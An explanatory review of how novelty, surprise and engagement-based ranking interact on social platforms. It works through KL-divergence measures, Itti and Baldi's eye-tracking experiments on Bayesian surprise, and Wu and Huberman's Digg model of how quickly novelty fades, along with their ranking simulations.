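# Novelty and engagement online, and what they mean for how platforms rank content

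## Novelty, surprise, engagement and how feeds are ranked

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X (formerly Twitter). On most large platforms, a program estimates how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or share each available post, and places the posts with the highest estimates near the top. Researchers call these actions, and the time a person spends looking at a post, engagement, so this method is called engagement-based ranking. The older alternative, a chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

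A common worry about engagement-based ranking is that it promotes new and surprising posts whether or not they are true or useful. The argument is that people notice such posts, so they click on them and share them more, and a program that ranks by predicted clicks and shares then moves them up the list. Each step sounds plausible, and researchers can test each one, but they need to define their terms carefully because "new" has at least three meanings, and "engagement" and "quality" each cover several things.

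### Scarce attention and the advertising business

The worry that information uses up people's attention starts with a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, on how organisations should cope with abundant information. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, which had multiplied, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Likewise, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2015). Readers therefore bear most of the cost of information. Simon liked to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

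His remedy was filtering, and he thought a good information system cuts the time a manager must spend receiving information. A feed also filters, picking a few posts from a great many, but the company that runs it usually wants users to spend more time on it, because longer visits leave room for more advertisements. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, took $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about 98%. It delivered 14% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each on average.

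Meta warns in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, that some changes to its feed ranking have reduced the time people spend on its products, and that this could hurt its financial results. Companies list many risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't indicate how large the effect is. Meta made those changes to improve the user's experience, which indicates that it sometimes accepts a loss of time spent.

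Experiments give a better idea of how much ranking affects time spent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and collects the public evidence on each point. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary feeds in the comparison also used many other ranking rules. Still, several platforms told the workshop that they had run similar long experiments and that the losses lasted for months or years.

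### Recent, novel and surprising

Simon's essay explains why attention is worth competing for, but not what attracts it. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who replied to Simon at the same event, offered a partial answer. As Caulfield (2018) summarises it in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, paying attention begins with picking out a target, such as something unfamiliar, a stranger, or something that does not fit. This list mixes two ideas, since a stranger is unlike the people one has met before, while a thing that does not fit clashes with what one believed. Online, there is a third idea to keep separate from both, which is how recently someone posted the item.

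Recency depends on when an item was posted, so it is the same for every reader. A weather forecast posted ten minutes ago is very recent, but if it is almost identical to yesterday's, someone who checks the forecast daily has seen hundreds like it and learns almost nothing from it.

Novelty to the user is how much an item differs from what that person has already seen or clicked on. A ten-year-old recipe for lentil soup is novel to someone who reads only about football, even though it changes none of their beliefs about anything that matters to them. The same recipe would be familiar to a keen cook.

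Surprise is how much an item changes what an observer believes. A cycling fan who has read hundreds of articles about one champion might find a five-year-old report that the champion failed a drugs test. The report is old and its subject is familiar, but it surprises the fan because it overturns their opinion of the champion. It would not surprise a fan who remembers the scandal.

Writers on online attention often fail to distinguish these. *On Online Attention Dynamics* (Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini, 2022), a review of research on how attention rises and falls online, lists novelty as a key factor in capturing attention and cites three findings in support. YouTube's developers reported in 2016 that users prefer "fresh" videos, meaning recently uploaded ones. In one week on Twitter, 45% of posts had never appeared before. And two days after YouTube suggested a set of videos alongside a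 given video, two-thirds of the suggestions had changed. The first finding concerns recency, the second describes what people wrote, and the third describes what YouTube's software did. None compares an item with what the user had already seen, so none can establish that people prefer what is novel to them.

### Putting a number on novelty

To test a claim about novelty, a researcher needs a measure of it. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write P(i) for the share of topic i in a new post and Q(i) for its share in the user's past posts. Then

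D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂( P(i) / Q(i) )

with the sum running over all topics. For each topic, one divides the new share by the old share, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the new share. With logarithms in base 2 the answer comes out in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a user's past posts are 80% sport and 20% politics, and a new post is 20% sport and 80% politics. Sport contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, and politics contributes 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, for a total of 1.2 bits. A post that is 70% sport and 30% politics, close to the user's usual mixture, scores only about 0.04 bits.

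The measure has some quirks that matter when reading research that uses it. A post entirely about sport scores 0.32 bits for this same user, eight times as much as the 70/30 post, even though the user mostly reads about sport. Because a single post tends to have one subject while a history is a blend, even quite ordinary posts score above zero. The order of the two distributions also matters. A post entirely about politics scores 2.3 bits against the user's history, but reversing the two gives an infinite score, because the history contains sport and the post doesn't. The score is also infinite whenever a post includes a topic absent from the user's history, so researchers have to adjust their data to avoid this.

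The result also depends on the categories. If the only topics were "sport" and "politics", the report of the champion's failed drugs test would score low on novelty for the cycling fan. KL divergence between topic mixtures therefore measures novelty to the user and can miss surprise entirely. The same formula can measure surprise if it compares an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something, a measure called Bayesian surprise.

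### How a ranking score works

The core of an engagement-based ranking system is a short piece of arithmetic, and it looks much the same from one company to another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe Instagram's version from inside Meta. Software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some out-of-network posts, meaning recommendations from accounts the user does not follow. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, save it, share it and so on. For time spent, the prediction is a number of seconds. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

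score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is a prediction for one action, and each w is the weight on that action. The system's late stage scores a few hundred candidates this way each time the user requests more posts. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same design at LinkedIn, where the actions include likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", meaning staying on a post longer than a set time.

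Meta's engineers tune the weights through live experiments to improve a few company-wide measures of success. The predictions depend heavily on each person's habits. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly) between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and how often that viewer had liked posts before. Much of a high "like" prediction therefore reflects the viewer and would be there for almost any post.

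Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. A routine, accurate report has a 4% predicted chance of a click and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.09. A startling claim has a 6% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share, so it scores 0.06 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.26, almost three times as much. If the platform counted only clicks, the startling claim would score just 1.5 times as much. Most of its lead therefore comes from the company's choice to weight shares so heavily. Facebook and Twitter have both at times given some actions many times the weight of a like.

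The sum has no term for accuracy, so the claim would score 0.26 even if it were false. It has no term for novelty either, so novelty can raise a post's score only by making people more likely to click on it or share it. Where users prefer familiar posts, the same sum ranks those posts higher. The probabilities in the example are assumptions, and only evidence can show whether startling claims attract more clicks and shares than routine reports in practice.

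Cunningham and colleagues note that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, and that most platforms put substantial weight on what they call quality metrics. A quality metric is a score that is the same for every viewer, such as a rating for informativeness or a penalty for spam. In the invented example, suppose the platform adds a quality score with a weight of 0.3, and the report scores 0.9 and the claim 0.3. The report now totals 0.36 and the claim 0.35, so the report moves ahead of the claim. The margin is narrow, and the order changes only if the quality score can distinguish the two posts, which is difficult.

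Quality terms in a ranking formula do not necessarily reduce a platform's audience. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid in style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and moved ahead of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality terms for a random set of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Many experiments last only a few weeks, so they could easily lead a platform to adopt the wrong change.

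### What counts as better discourse

People who say that ranking harms the quality of public discourse may mean several different things. One is accuracy, or whether the claims in circulation are true, which fact-checkers judge claim by claim. Another is source quality, or whether the publishers behind the posts have a record of careful reporting. Researchers usually measure this by rating whole websites, without checking individual stories. A third is hostility, or abuse of and contempt for other people and groups, which researchers measure by having readers or software score the language. The last is what people know, which researchers can find out only by asking them.

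Source reliability, accuracy, hostility and what readers learn need separate measures because one is often a poor guide to another. A reputable newspaper can print a mistake, a post full of contempt for the other party can be accurate, and a feed of accurate posts can leave readers no better informed if they already knew the content or scrolled past it. In the 2020 experiment, the roughly chronological feed raised the share of "untrustworthy" content among the posts people saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Yet Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom move attitudes such as satisfaction or political polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. The content of a feed is therefore weak evidence about the people reading it.

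Studying only the posts that users saw can also mislead researchers. Workshop participants widely reported that low-quality posts draw more engagement, but the posts in a ranked feed can give that impression even when it is false. If a platform shows a post only when its combined engagement and quality scores pass some threshold, a low-quality post needs high predicted engagement to appear, while a high-quality post needs little. Low quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated across all the posts on the platform.

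### Did novelty cause the engagement?

Before accepting a finding that people engage more with new things, we need to know whether the researchers measured novelty, in which sense, and whether it caused the engagement. A startling claim may spread because it is unlike what people have read before, but also because it is frightening, flatters one political side, or comes from an account with millions of followers. Ranking complicates this further, because a post that starts well climbs the feed, where more people see it and some click, so part of its engagement comes from the added exposure.

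The clearest way to separate these causes is an experiment that changes how novel an item is, or how much novelty a feed contains, for randomly chosen people and keeps everything else the same. Without such an experiment, researchers can compare the novelty of posts that spread with the novelty of posts that did not, then check whether the difference remains after controlling for other explanations. This method is weaker because researchers can't be sure they have thought of every other explanation. Some of the best-known research on engagement did not measure novelty.

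## Where people look: the surprise experiments of Itti and Baldi

The clearest evidence that surprising things attract attention comes from laboratory experiments that track people's eye movements. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, two computer scientists in California, ran the best-known of these experiments, and a later study of Twitter cited their work when explaining why users retweeted false news more than true news. To test whether surprise draws the eye, Itti and Baldi first needed a definition of surprise that a computer could calculate.

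### Surprise as a change of belief

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who has several hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability. When new data arrive, the observer revises the probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the revised beliefs and the old ones:

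S = Σ P(M|D) × log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

P(M) is the probability of hypothesis M before the observer saw the data D, P(M|D) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

A commuter thinks it equally likely that her train is running or cancelled. She finds the platform almost empty, which is nine times as likely if the train is cancelled, so her belief that it is cancelled rises from 50% to 90%. The possibility that the train is cancelled contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.76, and the possibility that it is running contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = −0.23, for a total of about 0.53 wows. The cycling fan who reads about the champion's failed drugs test experiences about 5.5 wows if the fan's confidence that the champion was clean falls from 99% to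 10%.

An older measure, surprisal, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so an event with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal depends only on how improbable the event was, and an improbable event may not change anyone's beliefs. Television static is the usual example. On a tiny screen with 100 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, any particular pattern has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so every frame carries 100 bits of surprisal. But someone who knows the screen is showing static expects random patterns, and no single pattern changes that belief, so the frames produce no wows.

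The first moment of static is different because a viewer who expected a programme learns that something has gone wrong with the television, which is a large change of belief, as Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. They also show that surprise depends heavily on the hypotheses a person has in mind. Someone who expects CNN and gets the BBC is a little surprised, while someone who understands no English, and thinks of both as channels they can't follow, is hardly surprised at all.

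### Eight viewers and fifty clips

Itti and Baldi described the experiment in an earlier conference paper with the same title. Eight people aged 23 to 32 watched video clips while a camera tracked their right eye 240 times a second. The 50 clips totalled 46,489 frames, a little over 25 minutes, and included crowded streets by day and night, video games, news, sport and commercials. Four of the eight watched each clip. The researchers collected 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between points.

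Itti and Baldi's program divided each frame into small patches and ran 72 simple detectors on them, for features such as colour, the direction of edges, and motion. For each patch, it kept a probability distribution over simple models of what the patch had been showing, and it measured surprise by how far the latest frame shifted that distribution. By this measure, a light that starts to blink against a still background is surprising only briefly, as is a shower of randomly coloured pixels.

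Itti and Baldi compared surprise with five other metrics. Three were computed from a single frame: how much the brightness varies within a patch, how many edges it contains, and its entropy, or how unpredictable its pixels' brightness is. The other two were motion and saliency, which picks out patches that are outliers. For each saccade, they took each metric's value where the eye was about to land and at a point chosen at random from the whole screen. They repeated the random draw 100 times. A metric's score was the KL divergence between its values at the real landing points and at the random ones, so a score of zero would mean it predicted gaze no better than chance.

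All six metrics beat chance. Surprise did best, scoring nearly 20% higher than saliency, which came second, and 60% higher than entropy, the best single-frame metric. A map of where the other three viewers were looking at the time scored even higher, which gives a rough ceiling for any metric.

Itti and Baldi also reported that 72% of the saccades went to places more surprising than average. The figure rose to 76% for saccades where at least two viewers chose the same place, 80% for three and 84% for all four. Itti and Baldi acknowledge that agreement between viewers does not show that surprise attracted them, since four people may look at the same spot because it contains the only interesting object in the scene.

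The right comparison for the 72% is the share of random points that landed on places more surprising than average. That share would be 50% only if half of the screen were more surprising than average. In practice most of the screen scores close to zero, while a few patches score very highly and pull the average up. If a tenth of the screen scored 10 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 1, and a random eye movement would land on an above-average place only 10% of the time. Itti and Baldi do not give the share for random points, but it is probably well below 50%, in which case the result is stronger than a comparison with 50% suggests. Their KL scores already account for chance, so they are better evidence than the percentages.

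The researchers spread the random points evenly over the screen, but people who film videos tend to put the action near the middle, and viewers tend to look there. A metric could therefore raise its score just by giving high values to the middle of the screen. This would inflate the scores of all six metrics, though, so it does less to undermine the finding that surprise did best.

A second experiment gave a lower figure. In *Characterizing Surprise in Humans and Monkeys* (2006), Berg, Boehnke and colleagues showed 115 clips to four people and three rhesus monkeys. Places more surprising than average drew 59% of the humans' gaze shifts and 56% of the monkeys'. The share ranged from 35% to 77% depending on the type of clip, and the two species differed significantly only on outdoor sport. Itti and Baldi were both among the researchers, so this was not an independent check. Surprise may still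 have beaten chance where the share was 35%, for the reason just given, but the range suggests that how strongly it attracts gaze varies a lot with what people are watching, so any single percentage depends partly on the choice of clips.

### When surprise goes too far

Surprise may attract the eye, but experiments with infants suggest that the most surprising things do not hold attention longest. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, animations of a box that opened repeatedly, sometimes with a toy inside and sometimes empty. The chance of finding the toy varied between boxes. The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event from what the infant had already seen, and noted when the infant looked away for more than a second.

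Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very unexpected, so their attention followed an inverted U. They were least likely to look away at a surprisal of around 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%. The effect was small, as the chance of looking away rose by only about 5% for each step on the researchers' scale of how extreme an event was. In a second experiment, where 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each, the increase was 43% in the analysis that accounted for the order in which the toys appeared.

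Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, repeated the three-box test with five monkeys. The monkeys got sips of water at regular intervals wherever they looked, so they had no incentive to watch particular events. They too most often looked away from very predictable and very unexpected events, and they were quickest to look at objects whose appearance was moderately surprising. This pattern held when the researchers calculated surprisal from how often each object had appeared, but when they calculated it from the order of appearances, the pattern disappeared after they controlled for other factors.

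These studies measured surprisal, while Itti and Baldi measured Bayesian surprise, but that probably doesn't explain the different results. If an observer starts with no idea how often the toy will be in the box and then finds it there ten times in a row, an empty box would carry 3.6 bits of surprisal and 0.55 wows of Bayesian surprise. An eleventh appearance of the toy would carry 0.13 bits and 0.005 wows. The empty box is far more surprising by both measures, so infants who look away at such moments are also looking away from high Bayesian surprise.

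A better explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Itti and Baldi recorded where on the screen adults looked next, while Kidd and colleagues recorded when infants stopped watching. A loud bang makes people turn round, but they may soon lose interest if they can't work out what caused it. There is some evidence that adults share the infants' preference. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* notes earlier findings that adults favour images of medium complexity.

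Kidd and colleagues argue that the inverted U can explain why infants sometimes prefer new things and sometimes familiar ones. On their account, infants pay more attention to whichever option is closer to the middle of the curve, which is the less predictable one when both are very simple and the more familiar one when both are hard to make sense of.

### Novelty without surprise, and surprise without novelty

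Itti and Baldi tested surprise, though their experiment is often cited as evidence about novelty. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that the two involve different mental processes and that scientists regularly confuse them. Something is novel when a search of memory finds nothing close enough to it, and surprising when it violates a prediction, even if it is familiar. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button is surprised to find the car door locked, though a locked car door is not novel.

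Their most striking example is a comic piece by the composer Peter Schickele, which quotes a famous theme from a Beethoven symphony and then replaces Beethoven's ending with a banal one. The banal ending is common in Western music and Beethoven's is very rare, yet listeners burst out laughing at the banal one because they know the symphony and expect the original.

Barto and colleagues think that many experiments on "novelty" really measured surprise. In one standard design, researchers play a series of identical tones and then the moo of a cow, and they call the brain's response to the moo a novelty response, even though the participants have all heard a cow before. Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse because people can hardly predict something they have never come across, so novel things are usually surprising too. Barto and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell which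 of the two an experiment has found when nobody knows which mechanism the brain is using.

The distinction between novelty and surprise matters for feeds because a platform can estimate novelty from each user's recorded history, but to estimate surprise it would need to know what the user expects.

### From eye movements to feeds

Itti and Baldi's definition of surprise would apply to a news story as well as to a flash of light, and they suggested using it to find surprising documents on the web and to design surprising advertisements. Their experiment was much narrower. The model responded to colour, edges and motion, and they acknowledge that it left out viewers' higher-level beliefs. It would give a high score to a video that starts playing by itself, but almost the same score to a startling false headline and a dull true one in the same typeface.

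People's goals also affect what they notice. Zarcone and colleagues cite an experiment in which people counting the passes in a basketball video failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking across the scene. Someone searching a feed for a friend's photographs may miss surprising posts in the same way.

Looking at something is also very different from sharing it. Itti and Baldi's viewers each made about 100 saccades a minute, and few of these can have been deliberate. People decide whether to share a post, and may consider what their friends will think of it. The viewers also could not scroll on to another clip, so the experiment shows which part of a clip drew their eyes but not which clips they would have chosen.

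Studies of video games come closer to testing surprise about events and their meaning. In *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, Simonov, Ursu and Zheng used statistics from tournaments of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* to calculate how surprising a rational viewer would find the play, then modelled how surprise and suspense affect viewers' decisions to join and leave broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch. *Beliefs that Entertain*, an analysis of 2.8 million matches of the online game *League of Legends*, found evidence that players like surprise and suspense, and that they prefer surprises to come in clumps. Games suit this research because the score lets researchers estimate what a sensible observer should expect, and most posts in a feed have no equivalent.

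With text, researchers more often use surprisal, because a language model can supply each word's probability. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), for example, uses a small version of the language model GPT-2 to score the people and things that a document mentions. Surprisal predicts how people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that it accounted for reading ease better than the other measures tested. But readers move faster through predictable words and skip more of them, so a long look at an unpredictable sentence may only mean that the sentence is hard. A platform that counts time spent on a post as engagement, as LinkedIn does, could reward difficult writing as well as interesting writing.

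Other recent papers use "surprise" or "novelty" for quantities that leave out the reader's beliefs. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) scores a headline's surprise by how unusual its combination of words is, so a plainly worded report of a shocking event could score low. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) measures the novelty of Donald Trump's posts on Truth Social, his social network, by comparing each day's posts with those of the previous seven days. This can detect a change of subject, but not whether the subject is new to his followers, who may have read about it elsewhere. The study was also not about engagement.

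*A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) links novelty to attention online. Scientific papers mentioned on Twitter were more novel than average, and the gap was wider when the researchers weighted papers by how many users mentioned them. Mainstream news outlets favoured novel papers even more strongly, so feed ranking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Novelty here is a property of the paper and doesn't depend on what the user had read before. Novel papers may also attract attention because they are more important.

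Even a good measure of what readers expect might not predict every kind of engagement. *Modeling Story Expectations to Understand Engagement* (2024) estimated what readers thought would happen next in a story and related this to whether they read on, commented or voted for it. Reading on, commenting and voting each depended on a different combination of the story's content so far and what readers expected next.

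## How fast stories lose their novelty: Digg, 2006 to 2008

Eye-tracking experiments show what draws a person's gaze from one moment to the next, but not how long something new keeps attracting people. Measuring that takes a record of a large crowd reacting to the same item as it ages, which the vote counts on Digg, a news site with about a million users, provided. Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman, researchers at HP, used them to estimate how quickly a story loses its appeal, and then to work out which order of stories would attract the most clicks. In their work, novelty means only how recently a story reached Digg's front page, so a story can count as new even for a reader who saw it elsewhere the day before.

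### How Digg worked

Digg's users chose its contents. Anyone could submit a link to an interesting story, and it appeared at once on a page called "Upcoming Stories". Other users who liked the story could "digg" it, which added one to a count beside the headline. Users could also follow each other. According to *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, a study of Digg and Twitter, each user saw a stream of friends' recommendations with the most recent at the top. When a second friend dugg the same story, it gained a badge but did not move up the stream.

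A story that collected enough diggs quickly enough moved to the front page, which had 15 slots. The newest arrival went at the top, pushing the others down by one and the oldest off the page. Nearly 30,000 stories reached the front page in 2006, or about 80 a day. A few very popular ones stayed visible for much longer in a "Top 10" list at the side.

### A model of fading interest

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, began with a story that never goes stale. Each minute, some of the people who know about it pass it on, so its digg count grows by a random fraction X(t) of its current size. If that fraction were 5% every minute, a story with 100 diggs would have about 35,000 two hours later. Real stories slow down long before that, so Wu and Huberman multiplied the growth by a novelty factor r(t), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero:

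N(t) = (1 + r(t)X(t)) × N(t−1)

N(t) is the digg count t minutes after the story reaches the front page. Once r(t) has fallen to 0.2, a story that would have grown by 5% in a minute grows by only 1%.

X(t) varies from minute to minute, but its average, μ, is the same for every story, so the model doesn't account for quality. In the model, a careful investigation and a hoax have the same expected growth, and any difference between their totals is due to chance. Later models dropped this assumption. The model in *Uncovering and Predicting the Dynamic Process of Collective Attention with Survival Theory* (Bao and Zhang, 2017) combines each item's own attractiveness with popularity and ageing, and it predicted attention better than rival models on two large datasets.

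Taking logarithms turns Wu and Huberman's chain of multiplications into a sum. Because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small,

log N(t) − log N(0) ≈ r(1)X(1) + r(2)X(2) + … + r(t)X(t)

A sum of many independent random amounts tends to follow a bell curve, so the logarithm of the digg count should too. The count itself is then log-normal, which means that most stories finish with broadly similar totals and a few finish with far more.

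The final digg counts for 2006 fit a log-normal pattern well. Their natural logarithms averaged 6.546, so the typical story got about 700 diggs, and roughly two-thirds of stories finished between 360 and 1,350. The highest counts were somewhat larger than expected from a log-normal pattern, which Wu and Huberman attributed to the lists that kept top stories on view. They also tracked 1,110 stories minute by minute, and these counts looked log-normal after two hours.

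All of these stories had already been promoted to the front page, so they were more alike than a site's full contents. On the fitted figures, the top 10% of front-page stories received about 27% of the diggs. On YouTube, the most popular 10% of videos had nearly 80% of the views, according to 2009 research cited by Castaldo and colleagues. The log-normal shape is fairly weak evidence for the model, since it could also appear if stories simply differed in appeal.

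As a further check, Wu and Huberman plotted the mean and the variance of log N(t) − log N(0), calculated across the 1,110 stories, against each other. They argued that the two should rise in proportion as the stories aged, and over 24 hours the points did lie on a straight line. But their algebra contains a slip. Multiplying a random amount by r multiplies its variance by r², not by r, so the model as written predicts a curve. A straight line fits a slightly different model, in which the randomness shrinks more slowly than the growth. The slip doesn't affect their estimate of r(t), which uses only averages.

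To get that estimate, they averaged the logarithms of the digg counts across stories. In minute t this average should rise by r(t) × μ. In the first minute r is 1, so the rise is simply μ, and dividing one by the other leaves r(t):

r(t) = [mean log N(t) − mean log N(t−1)] / [mean log N(1) − mean log N(0)]

If the average rose by 0.10 in the first minute and by 0.02 in the thirtieth, r(30) would be 0.2.

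### Sixty-nine minutes

The estimated factor fell very fast for two or three hours, and Wu and Huberman found that a simple formula described it:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 × t^0.4)

The formula gives about 0.37 after 10 minutes, 0.13 after an hour and 0.04 after three hours. The measured value at three hours was a little lower, under 0.03. This curve is called a stretched exponential. In ordinary exponential decay, such as radioactive decay, each halving takes the same time, but here r takes about 4 minutes to halve, another 18 to halve again and another 39 to halve a third time. Wu and Huberman suggest that the shape comes from averaging stories that fade at different speeds, depending on their topic and the time of day.

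They also reported a half-life of 69 minutes, the time by which half of the area under the r(t) curve has accumulated and a story has had half of its expected growth on a logarithmic scale. This is different from the time r takes to halve and the time a story takes to collect half its diggs. A story that will multiply its diggs 16-fold in all has multiplied them 4-fold after 69 minutes, and so has only a quarter of its final total. The digg counts suggest that stories take longer than this to collect half their diggs. The typical story among the 1,110 had about 370 diggs after two hours, roughly half the typical final total for 2006.

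### Did stories fade because they were old or because they slid down the page?

Stories moved down Digg's front page as they aged. Wu and Huberman acknowledged that diggs slowed because stories became both less new and less prominent, but r(t) combined the two effects. They noted that the 69-minute half-life matched the one or two hours a story usually spent on the front page. The half-life could mean that people lost interest in a story in about an hour, or only that they stopped digging it once they no longer saw it.

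Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Popularity, Novelty and Attention*, tried to separate the effect of novelty from that of position. They modeled a story's logarithmic growth per minute as about a(i) × r(t), where a(i) is the position factor for slot i and r(t) is the novelty factor at age t. Then they measured growth in each slot, whichever story was there. New stories arrived at irregular intervals, so the top slot held some stories that were a few minutes old and others that were much older. Across 1,220 measurements in that slot, growth still fell steeply with age.

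The position factor was 0.120 for the top slot and 0.106 for the one below, so a story in the top slot grew about 13% faster than one of the same age in the next slot. The average over all 15 slots was 0.08, two-thirds of the top slot's value. Age had a much larger effect than position, since an hour's ageing cut growth by 87%. The rate at which new stories arrived also suggests that position mattered less. With one new story every 20 minutes, a story would drop only about three places in its first hour and take five hours to pass through all 15 slots, longer than the one or two hours given in the earlier paper.

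Wu and Huberman reused the 2007 decay curve rather than estimating a new one for each slot. They had measured that curve on stories that were sliding down the page, so r(t) probably still includes some of the effect of position.

A bigger problem with reading r(t) as interest is that it measures growth relative to the diggs a story already has, so it falls even if new diggs arrive at a constant rate. A story that starts with 50 diggs and gains 5 a minute grows by 10% in the first minute but by only 0.9% in a minute about 100 minutes later. Its r would by then be about 0.1, close to the 0.08 that the Digg formula gives, even though people were still digging it at the same rate. Diggs on the real site did slow after a couple of hours, so the fading was real, but much of the steep early fall in r could come from the assumption that popularity feeds on itself. Stories also ran out of regular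 visitors to digg them, because each visitor could digg a story only once.

### Which order earns the most diggs?

Digg showed the newest stories first, and Wu and Huberman asked whether another order would have led to more diggs. They simulated the front page using the decay curve and position factors they had estimated. The simulated page had 15 stories, each starting with one digg, and time moved in five-minute steps. A new story arrived every 20 minutes on average, and whichever story then ranked lowest dropped out for good. They ran each ranking rule for 100,000 steps, or almost a year of simulated time.

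| Rule | Score that decides the order | Diggs earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Most recent arrival | 514,315 |
| Most popular first | N | 355 |
| Greedy | N × r | 452,402 |
| Mixed | N^0.6 × r | 556,444 |

Ranking by popularity did so badly because the same 15 stories stayed on the page. Every new story arrived with one digg, ranked below them, and dropped out immediately. The original 15 soon lost their novelty and earned almost nothing more, finishing with about 24 diggs each, or 355 in total. Newest-first earned slightly less per story, about 21 diggs, but it put some 25,000 stories on the page. This was the crudest version of popularity ranking. A real site could keep the page changing by counting only the diggs of the past day, or by giving new stories somewhere else to gather diggs, as Digg did with its "Upcoming" page.

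The greedy rule is a stronger alternative. It ranks stories by N × r, which is proportional to the number of diggs each would get in the next five minutes if they all had the same position. Suppose an hour-old story has 12 diggs and a new one has just arrived with one. The older story scores 12 × 0.13 = 1.56 and the new one scores 1, so the greedy rule puts the older story on top. This gets more diggs in the next five minutes, but it gives the new story a lower position in its first minutes, when a high one would help it most.

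Raising N to the power 0.6 reduces the advantage of popularity. The hour-old story now scores 0.57, so the new one goes above it, though an hour-old story with 40 diggs would score 1.2 and stay on top. This mixed rule earned 8% more than newest-first and 23% more than the greedy rule. Wu and Huberman wrote that the simulation confirmed Digg was using the right strategy, but it showed only that the strategy beat two other simple rules. They did not explain why 0.6 worked better than 1 or claim that it was the best possible weight.

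Huberman later tried a related method on Twitter. *Deciding what to display* (Servia-Rodríguez, Huberman and Asur, 2014) sorted 27,548 tweets from five news organisations by age and number of retweets, with ten levels of each. Interest faded even faster than on Digg. Tweets between 20 minutes and an hour old gained retweets at 7% of the rate of tweets in their second minute. The method predicted which tweets would go on to attract the most attention, but no users saw a timeline ordered this way, so the study can't show that it would have increased engagement. Twitter's timeline also showed the newest tweets first at the time, so the effects of age and position were again hard to separate.

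### Why the best order flips

Newest-first won because interest in Digg stories faded quickly. To see what would happen if it faded more slowly, Wu and Huberman replaced the second 0.4 in the decay formula with a variable, β:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 × t^β)

A smaller β means slower fading. In simulations of 10,000 steps with β above 0.34, newest-first did slightly better than the greedy rule and much better than popularity. With β below 0.33, popularity and the greedy rule both did much better than newest-first. The switch came at about 0.335, where the curve differs only modestly from Digg's. At that value, r is 0.21 after an hour, compared with 0.13 on Digg, and 0.07 after five hours, compared with 0.02.

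The reason is a trade-off between keeping a story and replacing it. Newest-first replaces the whole page about every five hours, and each fresh set of stories starts growing from one digg. Popularity-first keeps the original set, whose diggs go on multiplying for as long as any interest remains. Over a period of T minutes, newest-first gets through T/300 sets of stories, so keeping the originals is better only if their remaining interest would multiply their diggs by more than T/300. Wu and Huberman expressed this as an approximate condition for popularity to win:

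(average position factor) × (area under r(t) after 300 minutes) > log(T/300)

Over 50,000 minutes (about five weeks), the original stories' diggs would need to grow another 167-fold after the first five hours. With Digg's decay curve, they would grow only about 1.5-fold. Slower fading increases the area under the tail of the curve, and the number of diggs grows exponentially with that area. A small increase in the area therefore has a large effect on diggs, which is why the best order changes so abruptly.

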